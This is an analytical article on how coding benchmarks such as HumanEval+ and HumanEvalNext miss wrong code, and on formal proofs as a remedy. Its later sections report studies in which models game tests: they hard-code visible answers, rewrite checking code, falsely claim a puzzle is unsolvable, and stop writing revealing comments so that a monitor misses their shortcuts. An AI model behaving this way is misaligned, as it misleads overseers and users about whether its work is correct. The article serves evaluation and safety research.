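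A slow algorithm passes if the test inputs are small. To check whether a list contains a duplicate, a function might compare every pair of items. That takes 45 comparisons for a list of 10 and about 500 billion for a list of a million, which would take Python hours. Most of the generated lists are short, and each test has a time limit of at least 200 milliseconds, so the function would pass easily. Its outputs are always right, so it is incorrect only if the task implies that it should handle long lists.

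Finally, differential testing can't detect a mistake that the model's answer shares with the reference solution, even when the tests include an input that triggers it. For example, if both functions treat every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, they both return True for 1900, and the test passes. The correct result is False, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. The reference solutions that Liu and colleagues rewrote make shared mistakes less likely, but don't rule them out.

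More test inputs could eventually expose the prime-number function, but the factorial and leap-year functions would still pass until someone corrected the contract or the reference solution.

### HumanEvalNext, a revision by hand

Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues at Delft University of Technology revised all 164 HumanEval tasks by hand to create HumanEvalNext, which they present in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (2025). They started from the original HumanEval rather than HumanEval+, partly because they found that flaws in the original persist in later versions.

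Task 47, for example, asks for the median of a list, and its docstring gives the median of [-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20] as 15. The two middle numbers in the sorted list are 6 and 10, so the median is 8. Adding tests doesn't correct a wrong example in the prompt. Koohestani and colleagues also write that versions with more tests took their expected outputs from the original, faulty solutions. That criticism doesn't fit HumanEval+, because its reference solutions were rewritten.

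The team made several kinds of changes:

- They corrected wrong and inefficient reference solutions.
- They rewrote unclear descriptions and added type annotations, which state the data type of each argument. Only the first 30 tasks had these before.
- They added tests with negative numbers, zeros, empty inputs and unusual symbols, and chose inputs on and around the boundaries in each description.
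- They removed some of the worked examples from prompts that had many.
- They changed various tasks to make them harder.

HumanEvalNext has 2,551 assertions, compared with 1,325 in HumanEval. It averages about 16 per task, far fewer than the 764 per task in HumanEval+, but a person chose each one deliberately. The revision reduced the number of tasks with fewer than five assertions from 34 to 2. It took more than 100 hours, and a second person spent another 16 hours reviewing it. As of December 2025, the team had published only half of the revised tasks, so outsiders could not yet check the rest.

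The team tested ten open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The table gives their pass@1 scores.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | HumanEvalNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nxcode-CQ | 87.2% | 83.5% | 51.2% |
| CodeQwen1.5 | 87.2% | 45.7% | 11.0% |
| deepseek-coder | 80.2% | 71.3% | 58.5% |
| starcoder2 | 77.4% | 60.0% | 43.3% |
| Magicoder | 76.8% | 71.3% | 53.7% |
| Artigenz-Coder | 75.6% | 72.6% | 53.7% |
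| starchat2 | 73.8% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| codegemma | 60.4% | 51.8% | 41.5% |
| CodeLlama | 50.6% | 34.1% | 29.9% |
| stable-code | 30.7% | 25.6% | 1.8% |
| Average | 70.0% | 58.7% | 38.8% |

Koohestani and colleagues report average drops of 31.22% from HumanEval to HumanEvalNext and 19.94% from HumanEval+ to HumanEvalNext. The averages in the table confirm that both figures are percentage points; the relative drops are 45% and 34%. EvalPlus's "up to 28.9%" is a relative drop, so comparing it with the 31.22% would be misleading. The comparable average drop from HumanEval to HumanEval+ is 11.3 points, or 16% in relative terms.

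### Problems with the averages

CodeQwen1.5 distorts these averages. If its first two scores come from the same answers, 68 of the answers that passed the base tests, or 48%, failed the extended ones. None of the 26 models that Liu and colleagues tested lost more than 23% this way.

CodeQwen1.5's fall to 11% on HumanEvalNext seems more likely to come from a prompt that didn't suit the model, or from scores from two different versions of it, than from leaked test data, which Koohestani and colleagues suggest may be the cause. Leaked answers could explain a drop on the tasks that the team rewrote, but not the drop on HumanEval+, which keeps the original tasks, because most memorized solutions would pass there too. When the team revised 100 MBPP tasks in the same way, CodeQwen1.5 fell from 53% to 40%, almost exactly the average drop of 13.4 points. Without CodeQwen1.5, the average drop to HumanEvalNext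 is 26.2 points from HumanEval and 18.3 from HumanEval+.

The scores also suggest that the three columns don't come from one procedure. With one answer per task, every score must correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 164. All ten HumanEvalNext scores do, but three of the HumanEval scores (30.72%, 80.22% and 87.23%) and one of the HumanEval+ scores (60.00%) do not. Those four may be averages over several answers or come from another source. In either case, part of the drop could reflect the different setup.

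### Stronger tests or harder tasks

HumanEval+ mainly changes the tests, while HumanEvalNext changes both the tests and the tasks. Excluding CodeQwen1.5, the stronger tests in HumanEval+ lower the average score by about 8 points, and HumanEvalNext lowers it by another 18. The 18-point drop combines the effects of better-chosen tests, additional requirements, new wording and fewer worked examples. The study doesn't isolate any of these changes, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from wrong code that HumanEval+ had accepted.

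One could look for wrong code that HumanEval+ accepts by running answers written for the original prompts on the new tests, using only tasks whose requirements stayed the same. Any answer that passed HumanEval+ but failed the new tests might be wrong, and a person could read it to check. Koohestani and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

The scores suggest that HumanEval+ and HumanEvalNext measure somewhat different things. Three models tie at 71.3% on HumanEval+ but score 43.3%, 53.7% and 58.5% on HumanEvalNext. Greater difficulty probably plays a part, since the team set out to make HumanEvalNext harder. About 30% of the models failed even its easiest tasks, though two of those models were probably stable-code and CodeQwen1.5, which solved only 3 and 18 tasks.

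The team also had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the descriptions, solutions and tests automatically. The ten models averaged 21.6% on that version, 17 points below their average on the manual one. Two reviewers who compared the versions task by task slightly preferred the automatic one. But the team noticed that some of its reference solutions made unintended assumptions, so part of the 17-point drop may reflect correct code failing rather than more wrong code being caught.

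### What a proof adds to a test

Even carefully chosen tests leave some inputs out, so Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should also require proofs. Liu and colleagues had already named formal verification as a possible next step for EvalPlus.

A proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. It usually has a precondition, which describes the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the correct output. For HumanEval task 58, which asks for the sorted common elements of two lists, the postcondition could consist of two statements:

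1. A value is in the result exactly when it is in both lists.
2. Each element of the result is smaller than the next one.

ChatGPT's faulty function for this task satisfies the first statement but not the second. A correctness proof would have to cover every pair of lists, but the function wrongly returns [8, 1, 6] for one pair. That counterexample disproves the claim, so no valid proof exists.

To see how a short proof can cover infinitely many inputs, take a loop that adds up the whole numbers from n down to 1. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, use this example:

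```python
def total(n):        # precondition: n is zero or more
    s = 0
    while n > 0:
        s = s + n
        n = n - 1
    return s         # postcondition: n(n + 1)/2 for the original n
```

The proof starts with a prediction. At the beginning of any round, with running total s and remaining number n, the final result will be s + n(n + 1)/2. If n is 0, the loop stops and returns s, as predicted. Otherwise, one round changes s to s + n and n to n − 1. The prediction from these new values is

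(s + n) + (n − 1)n/2 = s + n(n + 1)/2

which is the same as before. Since the prediction never changes and is right at the end, it was also right at the start, when s was 0. The loop must also end, because n falls by 1 each round and stops at zero.

Programs such as Lean can mechanically check each step of an argument like this. Lean's kernel, the small core that does the checking, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), which trains a model to write such proofs, excludes two Lean features that would bypass this checking.

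Amrollahi and colleagues accept that stronger tests fix many practical problems, but they note that unchecked inputs are not the only limit, since no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct, or even whether it will ever stop. A proof checker avoids this difficulty because it only has to verify a proof that someone else supplies for one particular program.

Giving the model a specification before it writes any code also helps, because the specification states what the program must do with inputs that an ordinary description may not cover, such as an empty list or a negative number.

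### Programs that nobody proved right or wrong

To measure how often models can supply such evidence, Amrollahi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 on two benchmarks of short Lean programs. Verina has 189 tasks. VeriBench has 153, of which 55 are adapted from HumanEval. The models received the specification, but not the reference program or its proof. Each answer then went through up to four steps:

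1. Lean compiled the program. The model could retry up to three times.
2. The benchmark's tests ran. A program that failed any of them went no further.
3. The same model tried to prove its program correct, with up to 50 attempts and Lean's error messages after each failure.
4. If that didn't work, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove that the program violates the specification on some valid input.

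| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | GPT-5.1, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not get through compilation | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Passed the tests, proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed the tests, proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, neither proved | 113 (60%) | 101 (53%) | 59 (39%) | 43 (28%) |

Altogether, 382 programs passed the tests. The models proved 66 of them correct and none wrong, which leaves 316 undecided.

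Each of these 316 programs is undecided either because it is correct but the model can't prove it, or because it is wrong but the model can't find and prove a counterexample. The table doesn't show how many are wrong, so it is compatible with any error rate from 0% to 83% among the programs that passed.

Amrollahi and colleagues describe their result as an "evidence gap", not an estimate of how often tests accept wrong code. They concede that most of the undecided programs are probably correct, because the tasks are small, the models are strong, and every case they inspected was correct.

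Other studies also find that proving a program correct is much harder for models than writing one that passes tests. In *WybeCoder* (2026), the share of problems for which models wrote a program that passed the tests quickly approached 100% as they made more attempts, while the share with a proof rose much more slowly. *AlgoVeri* (2026) counts a correct program as a failure if its proof is missing, and warns that its scores therefore measure mathematical reasoning as well as coding.

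The absence of any disproof is also weak evidence that the programs are correct. To disprove a program, a model has to guess an input on which it fails, and Lean has no built-in search for such inputs. Both benchmarks include a reference program, so one could search for wrong code more directly by generating thousands of inputs, as EvalPlus does, and comparing the outputs of the 316 undecided programs with those of the reference programs. Amrollahi and colleagues don't report such a search.

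They argue that a user who receives code without a proof has no machine-checked reason to trust it, even if it is correct, so their case for proofs doesn't depend on finding wrong programs. Whether this justifies changing a benchmark depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Requiring proofs would greatly understate how often today's models write correct code, but tests can't measure whether a model can deliver code with a guarantee.

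### The specification can also be wrong

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may not fully describe what people want. If the specification for task 58 contained only the second statement, that each element is smaller than the next, a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The proof would be valid, but a single ordinary test would show that the function is wrong.

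A proof also wouldn't catch all the faults described earlier. It would catch the one in the prime-number function, because it must cover every number, including 10,201. But a precondition that excludes 0 would hide the fault in the factorial function, just as the contract did, and the faulty leap-year function would satisfy a specification that omits the rule about centuries. A slow program can be proved correct, because an ordinary specification doesn't limit running time.

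Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that specifications can be wrong, but consider them easier to review than tests. A specification is a single written statement of the property to check, whereas a reader of tests has to guess that property from a collection of examples. The researchers propose that experts review each specification once, when the benchmark is built.

One of their examples shows why review is necessary. SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, had a function that lists the rearrangements in which no item keeps its original place. An error made it include some wrong ones, and the library's tests missed this. The team wrote a Lean specification that the faulty code violates and the corrected code satisfies. But the specification only requires every accepted rearrangement to be valid, so a function that rejects all of them would also pass. The team chose this narrow property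 to separate the faulty version from the fixed one. They already knew what the error was when they wrote the specification, so the example doesn't show that one written beforehand would have caught it.

Benchmark designers now test specifications too. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes a benchmark of 946 Rust problems with expert-reviewed specifications. Each problem has a set of correct cases and a set of altered cases that a correct specification must reject. According to *Vero* (2026), earlier benchmarks had no way to detect errors in their own ground truth. Tests like these can catch some of those errors, but because they cover a finite number of cases, they can miss others.

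### Verified solutions to HumanEval

Zhai and colleagues tried to produce a program, a specification and a proof for every HumanEval task. The model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them using instructions that human experts had built up from earlier failures. The proofs used K, a system for defining the rules of a programming language and proving statements about programs written in it, with Lean for some of the mathematics. AI reviewers then checked the results for gaps between what the proofs established and what the tasks required.

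The final audits approved 162 tasks and raised concerns about two:

- **Task 59** asks for a number's largest prime factor. The proof showed that the program always agrees with a mathematical function defined by three equations, but nobody had proved that this function gives the largest prime factor. It had the same weakness as a comparison with a reference solution, although it covered every input.
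- **Task 125** splits a string at whitespace, meaning spaces, tabs and similar characters. Python recognizes 29 such characters, but the specification covered only four.

The team repaired both. For task 59, they added a Lean proof that the result is the number's largest prime factor. For task 125, they included all 29 characters and checked the new definition against Python's behavior on all 1,114,112 character codes.

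Zhai and colleagues report a success rate of 164 out of 164, but this counts approvals by AI auditors, not machine proofs that all the programs do what their descriptions ask. A human expert reviewed the two repairs, while the other 162 approvals came from the same family of models that wrote the programs. The proofs also apply only if a program finishes, so catching one that never stops would need a separate proof.

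The result also doesn't show what a model can do alone. In earlier audits, when GPT-5.6 Sol had to write its own rules for Python without the experts' instructions, 23 tasks passed and 100 failed. With the rules and instructions supplied, 97 passed and none failed, though the auditors had concerns about the other 67. This isn't a controlled comparison because the team changed its methods along the way.

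The rules for the programming language can contain errors too. An early version of the team's rules for Python gave 1 as the remainder of 7 divided by −3, while Python gives −2. A logically valid proof that used the wrong rule could reach a false conclusion about what the program does when run in Python.

In another experiment, agents had to write specifications for short loops whose operators had swapped meanings, so a minus sign might mean addition. Without the experts' instructions, 31 of 124 attempts left out inputs that the specification had to cover. Some covered only inputs for which the loop never runs, which makes the proof easy but nearly worthless. The benchmark detected these omissions by checking specific inputs.

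To test the auditors, Zhai and colleagues prepared a sound and a defective version of each of 12 HumanEval tasks. Some defective versions had a specification that was too weak, and others had wrong language rules or a proof about a different program. In one, an added rule skipped the faulty code and supplied the right result. The proof checker accepted all 24 versions, including the 12 defective ones.

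GPT-5.6 Sol then audited each version without knowing which ones had defects. It approved all 12 sound versions and found 10 of the 12 defects. The other two audits ended in technical errors without a verdict, and it found both defects when the team reran those audits. With only 12 defects, even a perfect result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 76%. The team also planted these defects deliberately, and a model's unintentional mistakes could be harder to find.

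## Models that aim at the tests instead of the task

EvalPlus searches for inputs that expose mistakes in honest attempts at a task. Reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train many coding models, can produce a different kind of failure. The model writes programs, a scoring program tests them, and the results determine which kinds of program the model becomes more likely to write. A program fitted to the tests can then earn the same reward as one that solves the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model gets a score or reward without doing the task the score was meant to measure.

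### How training can reward hard-coding

*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes a training loop that uses 311 MBPP tasks:

1. The model writes four programs for the same task.
2. The scoring program runs the task's unit tests on each one. The reward is the share of tests passed, minus a penalty if the code crashes or takes too long.
3. The training method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the group's average. It makes programs above the average more likely in future and programs below it less likely.
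4. If all four rewards are equal, there is nothing to learn from the comparison, so the model writes up to four more programs.

Nothing in this loop checks how a program produces its outputs. One MBPP task, which has three original tests, is to remove a character's first and last occurrence from a string. Suppose one program does this correctly, one deletes every occurrence, one looks up the three expected answers in a table, and one removes only the first occurrence. The first three programs pass all the tests and the last passes none, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so the lookup table scores 0.25 above average, the same as the correct program.

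Hard-coding matters most on tasks the model can't solve. Suppose training multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor until almost all of the model's programs pass. On a task where 50% of its programs are correct at the start and 1% are hard-coded, it ends with about 98% correct and 2% hard-coded. On a task where none are correct at the start and 1% are hard-coded, almost all of them end up hard-coded. Because the same model handles all the tasks, hard-coding could then spread to tasks it was able to solve.

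Training can reinforce hard-coding only after the model has written a hard-coded program. If 1% of its programs are hard-coded, about 8% of groups of eight will contain at least one, which gives training many chances to reinforce hard-coding over hundreds of steps.

*The Weakest Link* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which a model with half a billion parameters was trained with GRPO on MBPP and APPS problems. The reward was 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise, and the MBPP prompts included the assertions, as in the Google team's original setup. After training, the model copied the tests from the prompt into its code. It scored 92.0% pass@1 on 500 MBPP test problems, but only 1.8% on RSR, the study's own alternative measure. This model is very small, and larger ones can more often pass the tests on tasks this easy without cheating.

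### Why hidden tests help, and when they stop helping

A test hidden from the model keeps hard-coding from being rewarded. Suppose the string task also has a hidden test with "banana" and "a", for which only the correct program returns "bnan". The table shows how far each program's reward is above or below the group's average.

| Program | Three known tests | Hidden test added, all must pass | Hidden test added, reward is the share passed |
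|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the first and last occurrence | +0.25 | +0.75 | +0.375 |
| Deletes every occurrence | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.125 |
| Looks up the three known answers | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.125 |
| Removes only the first occurrence | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.625 |

With an all-or-nothing reward, a single hidden test can make the lookup table less likely. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the table still scores 0.75 by passing the visible tests. This is above the group's average, so training still reinforces the table, though less than the correct program. Partial credit therefore works best when most or all of the tests used for the reward are hidden.

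One reason to give partial credit anyway is that tests can be wrong. *X-Coder* (2026), a project that trains models for programming contests on synthetic tasks and tests, puts the error rate of its test labels at 5.27% per test. If errors are independent and each task has ten tests, about 42% of tasks will have at least one wrong test. An all-or-nothing reward would give a correct program nothing on those tasks, while partial credit would lower its average reward across all tasks by only about 5%. So the all-or-nothing reward, which discourages hard-coding most strongly, also needs the most reliable tests.

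HumanEval+ and MBPP+ can serve as hidden tests in this sense only if the model hasn't learned them. Leaving them out of the prompt isn't enough, because EvalPlus has published them and a model may have memorized them in training. The scoring program can also reveal them. If it reports the input and expected output of a failed test, the model can add that case to a lookup table and try again. Reporting only pass or fail reveals much less.

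Researchers have also begun to use the extra tests as a training reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) sets up two versions of training on 250 MBPP tasks, which differ only in whether the original MBPP tests or the extra MBPP+ tests determine the reward. It defines a task's leakiness as, among programs that pass the MBPP tests, the share that fail MBPP+. It measures this before training, using 16 programs the model writes for each task. If 10 of them pass the MBPP tests and 2 of those fail MBPP+, the leakiness is 20%.

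Leakiness measured before training mostly reflects mistakes made in attempting the task, since the model has not yet been rewarded for passing those tests. Even if a task's measured leakiness is zero, a lookup table could still pass its tests later. Once the MBPP+ tests determine the reward, a high MBPP+ score on the same tasks is weaker evidence of correct code, because training has selected for programs that pass those tests.

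### Countdown-Code and a small share of cheating examples

Measuring how often a model cheats requires a reliable way to recognize a real solution. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number puzzle for this. The model has to combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, if it has to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, one solution is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10.

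The model receives the puzzle in one file and the code that checks its solution in another, and it returns both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle, or changing the check. The training reward depends on whether the returned check passes. A separate calculation, which never affects the reward, compares the answer with the original puzzle. An answer that passes the returned check without solving the original puzzle counts as reward hacking.

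Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on examples written by a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. In about 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, o4-mini had cheated. Nobody had asked it to, but it occasionally did so when it couldn't find a solution. Developers commonly clean training data by keeping only the answers that pass, but this can't remove the cheating examples, because they pass too.

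Without this fine-tuning, two of eight open models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and the other six got better at the puzzle. After fine-tuning, more models learned to cheat. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated before, cheated in 96.3% of its answers when it gave its most likely answer to each puzzle, and in 85.0% when it sampled answers with more randomness. It also solved fewer puzzles without cheating than it had earlier in training. In the example above, it made a few attempts, generated a claim that 57 was out of reach, and changed the check.

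The effect varied a lot between models. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated even after fine-tuning, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. A further experiment fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating examples. Cheating began later with the 5% mix, but all three models still learned it. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two that had stayed below 20%, reached about 80% with every mix. The 5% mix contains only 100 cheating examples, fewer than the original data, so for this model their share of the data may matter more than their number, although the total amount of honest training also differed.

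The best evidence that the cheating examples caused the change is that cheating stayed near zero when the team removed them and repeated the same reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The share of puzzles solved without cheating rose to about 78%. Removing the cheating examples requires knowing which solutions are real, which is easy for arithmetic but harder for ordinary code, where weak tests can pass wrong solutions.

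### Does the habit carry over to HumanEval?

Khalifa and colleagues then gave HumanEval tasks to three of the models. Each prompt showed up to three of the task's tests and hid the rest. They gave each program and all the tests to a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, to check for cheating, such as copying values from the visible tests or returning a fixed value to satisfy them.

Among the programs that passed the visible tests, the share judged to be cheating rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. One program was supposed to return a number's largest divisor other than itself. The visible tests used 3 and 7, which are prime, so the right answer was 1 both times. The model's function always returned 1, with a comment explaining that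 this was to make the test pass.

In the training puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had cheated by changing the check, but on HumanEval the models mostly hard-coded visible answers. Khalifa and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit rewards, which seems plausible. But the HumanEval prompts still resembled the training puzzles. Both included a solution file, a test file, and a statement that the model would be graded only on whether the tests passed. The rates therefore don't apply to an ordinary HumanEval run.

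Cheating rates also depend on the number of honest passes. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 80 pass honestly and 3 pass by cheating. The cheating rate is 3/83, or about 4%. If training on puzzles damages its programming so that only 5 pass honestly and 3 still pass by cheating, the rate rises to 3/8, or 38%. Khalifa and colleagues have a good reason to leave out programs that fail the visible tests, since a model that failed everything would otherwise have a cheating rate of zero. Still, the rate should be read together with the number of programs that passed.

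The judge's labels matched human ones in 75% to 96% of HumanEval cases, depending on the model and stage of training. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.63 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of these figures don't fit a choice between only two labels, cheating and not cheating, because 75% agreement would then allow a kappa of at most 0.53, and the paper gives values of about 0.7 for such cases. Perhaps the annotators used more than two labels.

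For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning, the judge agreed with the labels 86% of the time. If the labeled sample was typical and every disagreement was a false alarm by the judge, the cheating rate would still be about 24%, far above the original 3%, so the increase is much more certain than the exact rates.

### Failing hidden tests is not proof of cheating

Khalifa and colleagues used a judge because a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may simply contain a mistake. In one example, a function had to add up how long a series of attacks lasts, counting overlapping periods only once. The model's code handled overlaps incorrectly, but it passed the visible tests because they had no overlaps. The code didn't copy any values from the tests, and Khalifa and colleagues classify it as an ordinary mistake. ChatGPT's answer to HumanEval task 58, which lost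 the order of its results, is a similar case.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking on 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads JSON files to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping tables one at a time, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The reward hacking gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one, so a program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 38 percentage points.

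The abstract reports that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the body of the paper, the figure is 27 points and describes the 90th percentile of the gap, the value that only a tenth of runs exceed. The typical gap may grow more slowly. Code size is also a poor predictor of the gap for any one task, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² of 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points among tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points among those with more than 25,000.

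The gap measures how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the code, whatever the reason. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, arguing that the specification already requires everything in the hidden tests. But a programmer can know that two features must work together and still make a mistake when combining them. Many of the failures could be honest mistakes of this kind, which fits the results well. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and large programs have more parts that can interact badly.

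In one run, an agent certainly cheated. It was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, but it wrote a 2,900-line program that looked up memorized test inputs in a table. Such a program does badly on hidden tests, but an unfinished compiler can too, so the pass rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

*EvilGenie* (2025) compared ways to detect reward hacking, in which a model aims to pass the tests instead of solving the task. It gave coding agents problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, in an environment where they could hard-code answers or edit the test files. The detection methods were hidden tests, language-model judges, checks for edits to the test files, and human review. The language-model judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Both OpenAI's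 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code engaged in explicit reward hacking.

Hidden tests are still useful for scoring. A hard-coded program that fails them correctly gets a low score, whether or not anyone identifies it as cheating. A judge is needed to explain why the program failed, or to decide whether training should punish it as an attempt to cheat.

Another approach is to use tests that contradict the task description, as in the 2025 benchmark ImpossibleBench. Code that follows the description must fail, so any pass shows that the model followed the tests instead. Khalifa and colleagues cite cheating rates of up to 76% for leading models on the benchmark's more realistic tasks. Such a pass is less likely to be a lucky mistake than a pass on ordinary tests, but "cheating" may sometimes be too harsh a word. When a description and a test disagree, as in MBPP task 590, a programmer could reasonably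 assume that the description is out of date.

### How often cheating raises the score

X-Coder provides evidence that a model can cheat fairly often with almost no effect on its benchmark score. The team read 700 programs by its trained model, four for each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems, and found a hacking pattern in 60 of them (8.6%). In 56 of these, the model had hard-coded memorized sample inputs and outputs, and the other four gave a constant or a similarly crude guess.

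| | Contains a hacking pattern | No hacking pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1 | 565 | 566 |
| Did not pass | 59 | 75 | 134 |

Of the 60 programs that hard-coded the samples, 59 failed every hidden test. The other one passed, but it also contained a correct general algorithm and didn't need the hard-coded samples. None of the 60 passed undeservedly, so excluding them would change the pass rate only because there would be fewer failures to count.

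In the table, 44% of the failed programs contained a hacking pattern, compared with 0.2% of those that passed. This suggests that the model mostly resorted to hard-coding when it couldn't solve a problem, much as o4-mini did with the number puzzles. Its score was accurate because the tests used for scoring were hidden. If the samples had been the only tests, most or all of the 56 hard-coded programs might have passed.

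*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when visible tests determined the reward. The study trained Qwen3-8B on contest problems, with up to three attempts at each. Without a penalty for cheating, 82% to 91% of the programs that passed the visible tests did so by cheating, and only 5% to 8% of all attempts passed those tests without cheating.

These runs don't fairly estimate how often the model would take shortcuts without encouragement, because the prompt instructed it to pass "by any means necessary" and counted recognizing the example inputs and printing the expected outputs as success. When Jiang and colleagues removed this permission and gave the problems to the model before reinforcement learning, it took shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts, compared with about 22% with the permission. The training runs show how strongly a reward can reinforce behavior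 that the prompt allows. Even a rate of 0.9% is enough for training to reinforce such programs, unless the reward penalizes them.

Jiang and colleagues also tested such a penalty. Their monitor reads the model's internal activity while it writes code and estimates whether it is taking a shortcut. A strong penalty based on this estimate reduced cheating to 1–5% of the programs that passed the visible tests. The share of attempts that produced honest programs passing both the visible and hidden tests rose from 3–6% to about 16–17%.

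The penalty has to be large enough that cheating earns less than failing honestly. A program that passes gets a reward of 1, and an honest program that fails gets 0. If the penalty for certain cheating is 0.5, a program that passes by cheating still gets 0.5, which is more than the honest failure gets. With this penalty, 81% of the passes on the visible tests were cheating, hardly fewer than with no penalty. With a penalty of 10, a program that passes by cheating gets −9, so failing honestly is better.

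A model can learn to get past a monitor, just as it can learn to pass tests without doing the task. In another experiment, the penalty came from a simple classifier based on the words in the code. Cheating became rare at first, but by step 240 it had returned to 46% of passing programs. The classifier missed 339 of 344 shortcuts. Earlier, most of the cheating programs had described the shortcut in a comment, but the model had largely stopped writing such comments.

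Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports widely varying rates of reward hacking among current commercial models. The security company Gray Swan found rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from 25 test scenarios, and a single failure would be 4%, so Gray Swan must have run the scenarios repeatedly or given partial scores. These figures don't measure how often the models would hard-code answers on HumanEval+, where they can solve almost every problem honestly.

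Some evidence suggests that the presence of a grader affects whether a model misbehaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model then cheated on other graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary version on tasks unrelated to grading. It did misbehave on those unrelated tasks when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. If other models react similarly, a habit of cheating is likely to appear on benchmarks.

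### When the model can alter the scoring

Added tests catch wrong code only if the scoring program runs them and records the results correctly. A model that can alter that program can turn a failure into a pass without knowing any of the tests, so even a suite of 764 tests, all kept secret, would not protect the score.

In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost exclusively by replacing the check with one that accepts anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without the fine-tuning examples, changed the target number instead, so its check still worked but was applied to a different puzzle. Protecting only the test file would have stopped the larger model's method but not the smaller model's.

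Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the checking code in files the model can't write to, and comparing the files before and after. This comparison finds all cheating in their environment, because any cheating there requires changing something other than the answer. They also tried telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to modify the checking code. Cheating fell, but with the strictest wording the model stopped solving puzzles altogether. Deducting reward for detected cheating worked better. Honest performance recovered, and with larger deductions the cheating rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%.

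Jiang and colleagues' results also suggest that access to the tests matters more than encouragement. When the model could edit the tests, it took shortcuts in 16.3% of attempts with the phrase "by any means necessary" in the prompt and in 19.5% without it. The prompt without the phrase still gave the model permission to edit both files, though.

EvalPlus users don't normally give the model a test file to edit, but the scoring program still runs code that the model wrote, and that code could tamper with the result. Fetanat's hardened scoring program addresses part of this risk by securing the function that writes the result before running the model's code. Making the test file read-only doesn't prevent a model from hard-coding answers if it can see the tests.

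## Public answers and near-perfect scores

The tests added in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ don't protect against contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. A model that has memorized a correct solution passes every correct test. Both benchmarks also keep the original task descriptions, apart from some repairs, and EvalPlus has published the added tests.

The extended tests can catch a memorized answer only if it is wrong. HumanEval's original solution to task 124, for example, fails them, but most of the original solutions are correct.

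A small drop from the base score to the extended score doesn't show that a model is free of memorized answers either. Suppose a model solves 100 HumanEval tasks correctly and passes the base tests on 10 more with wrong code that the extended tests catch. If it then memorizes correct answers to 30 of the remaining tasks, its base score rises from 110 to 140 and its extended score from 100 to 130, so the drop stays at 10 tasks.

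### How widely the tasks have spread

Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched public GitHub repositories for the HumanEval prompts. Every prompt appeared at least 43 times, with a median of 99. They also gave a commercial system shortened prompts that no longer specified the task fully, and it still produced HumanEval's exact solutions.

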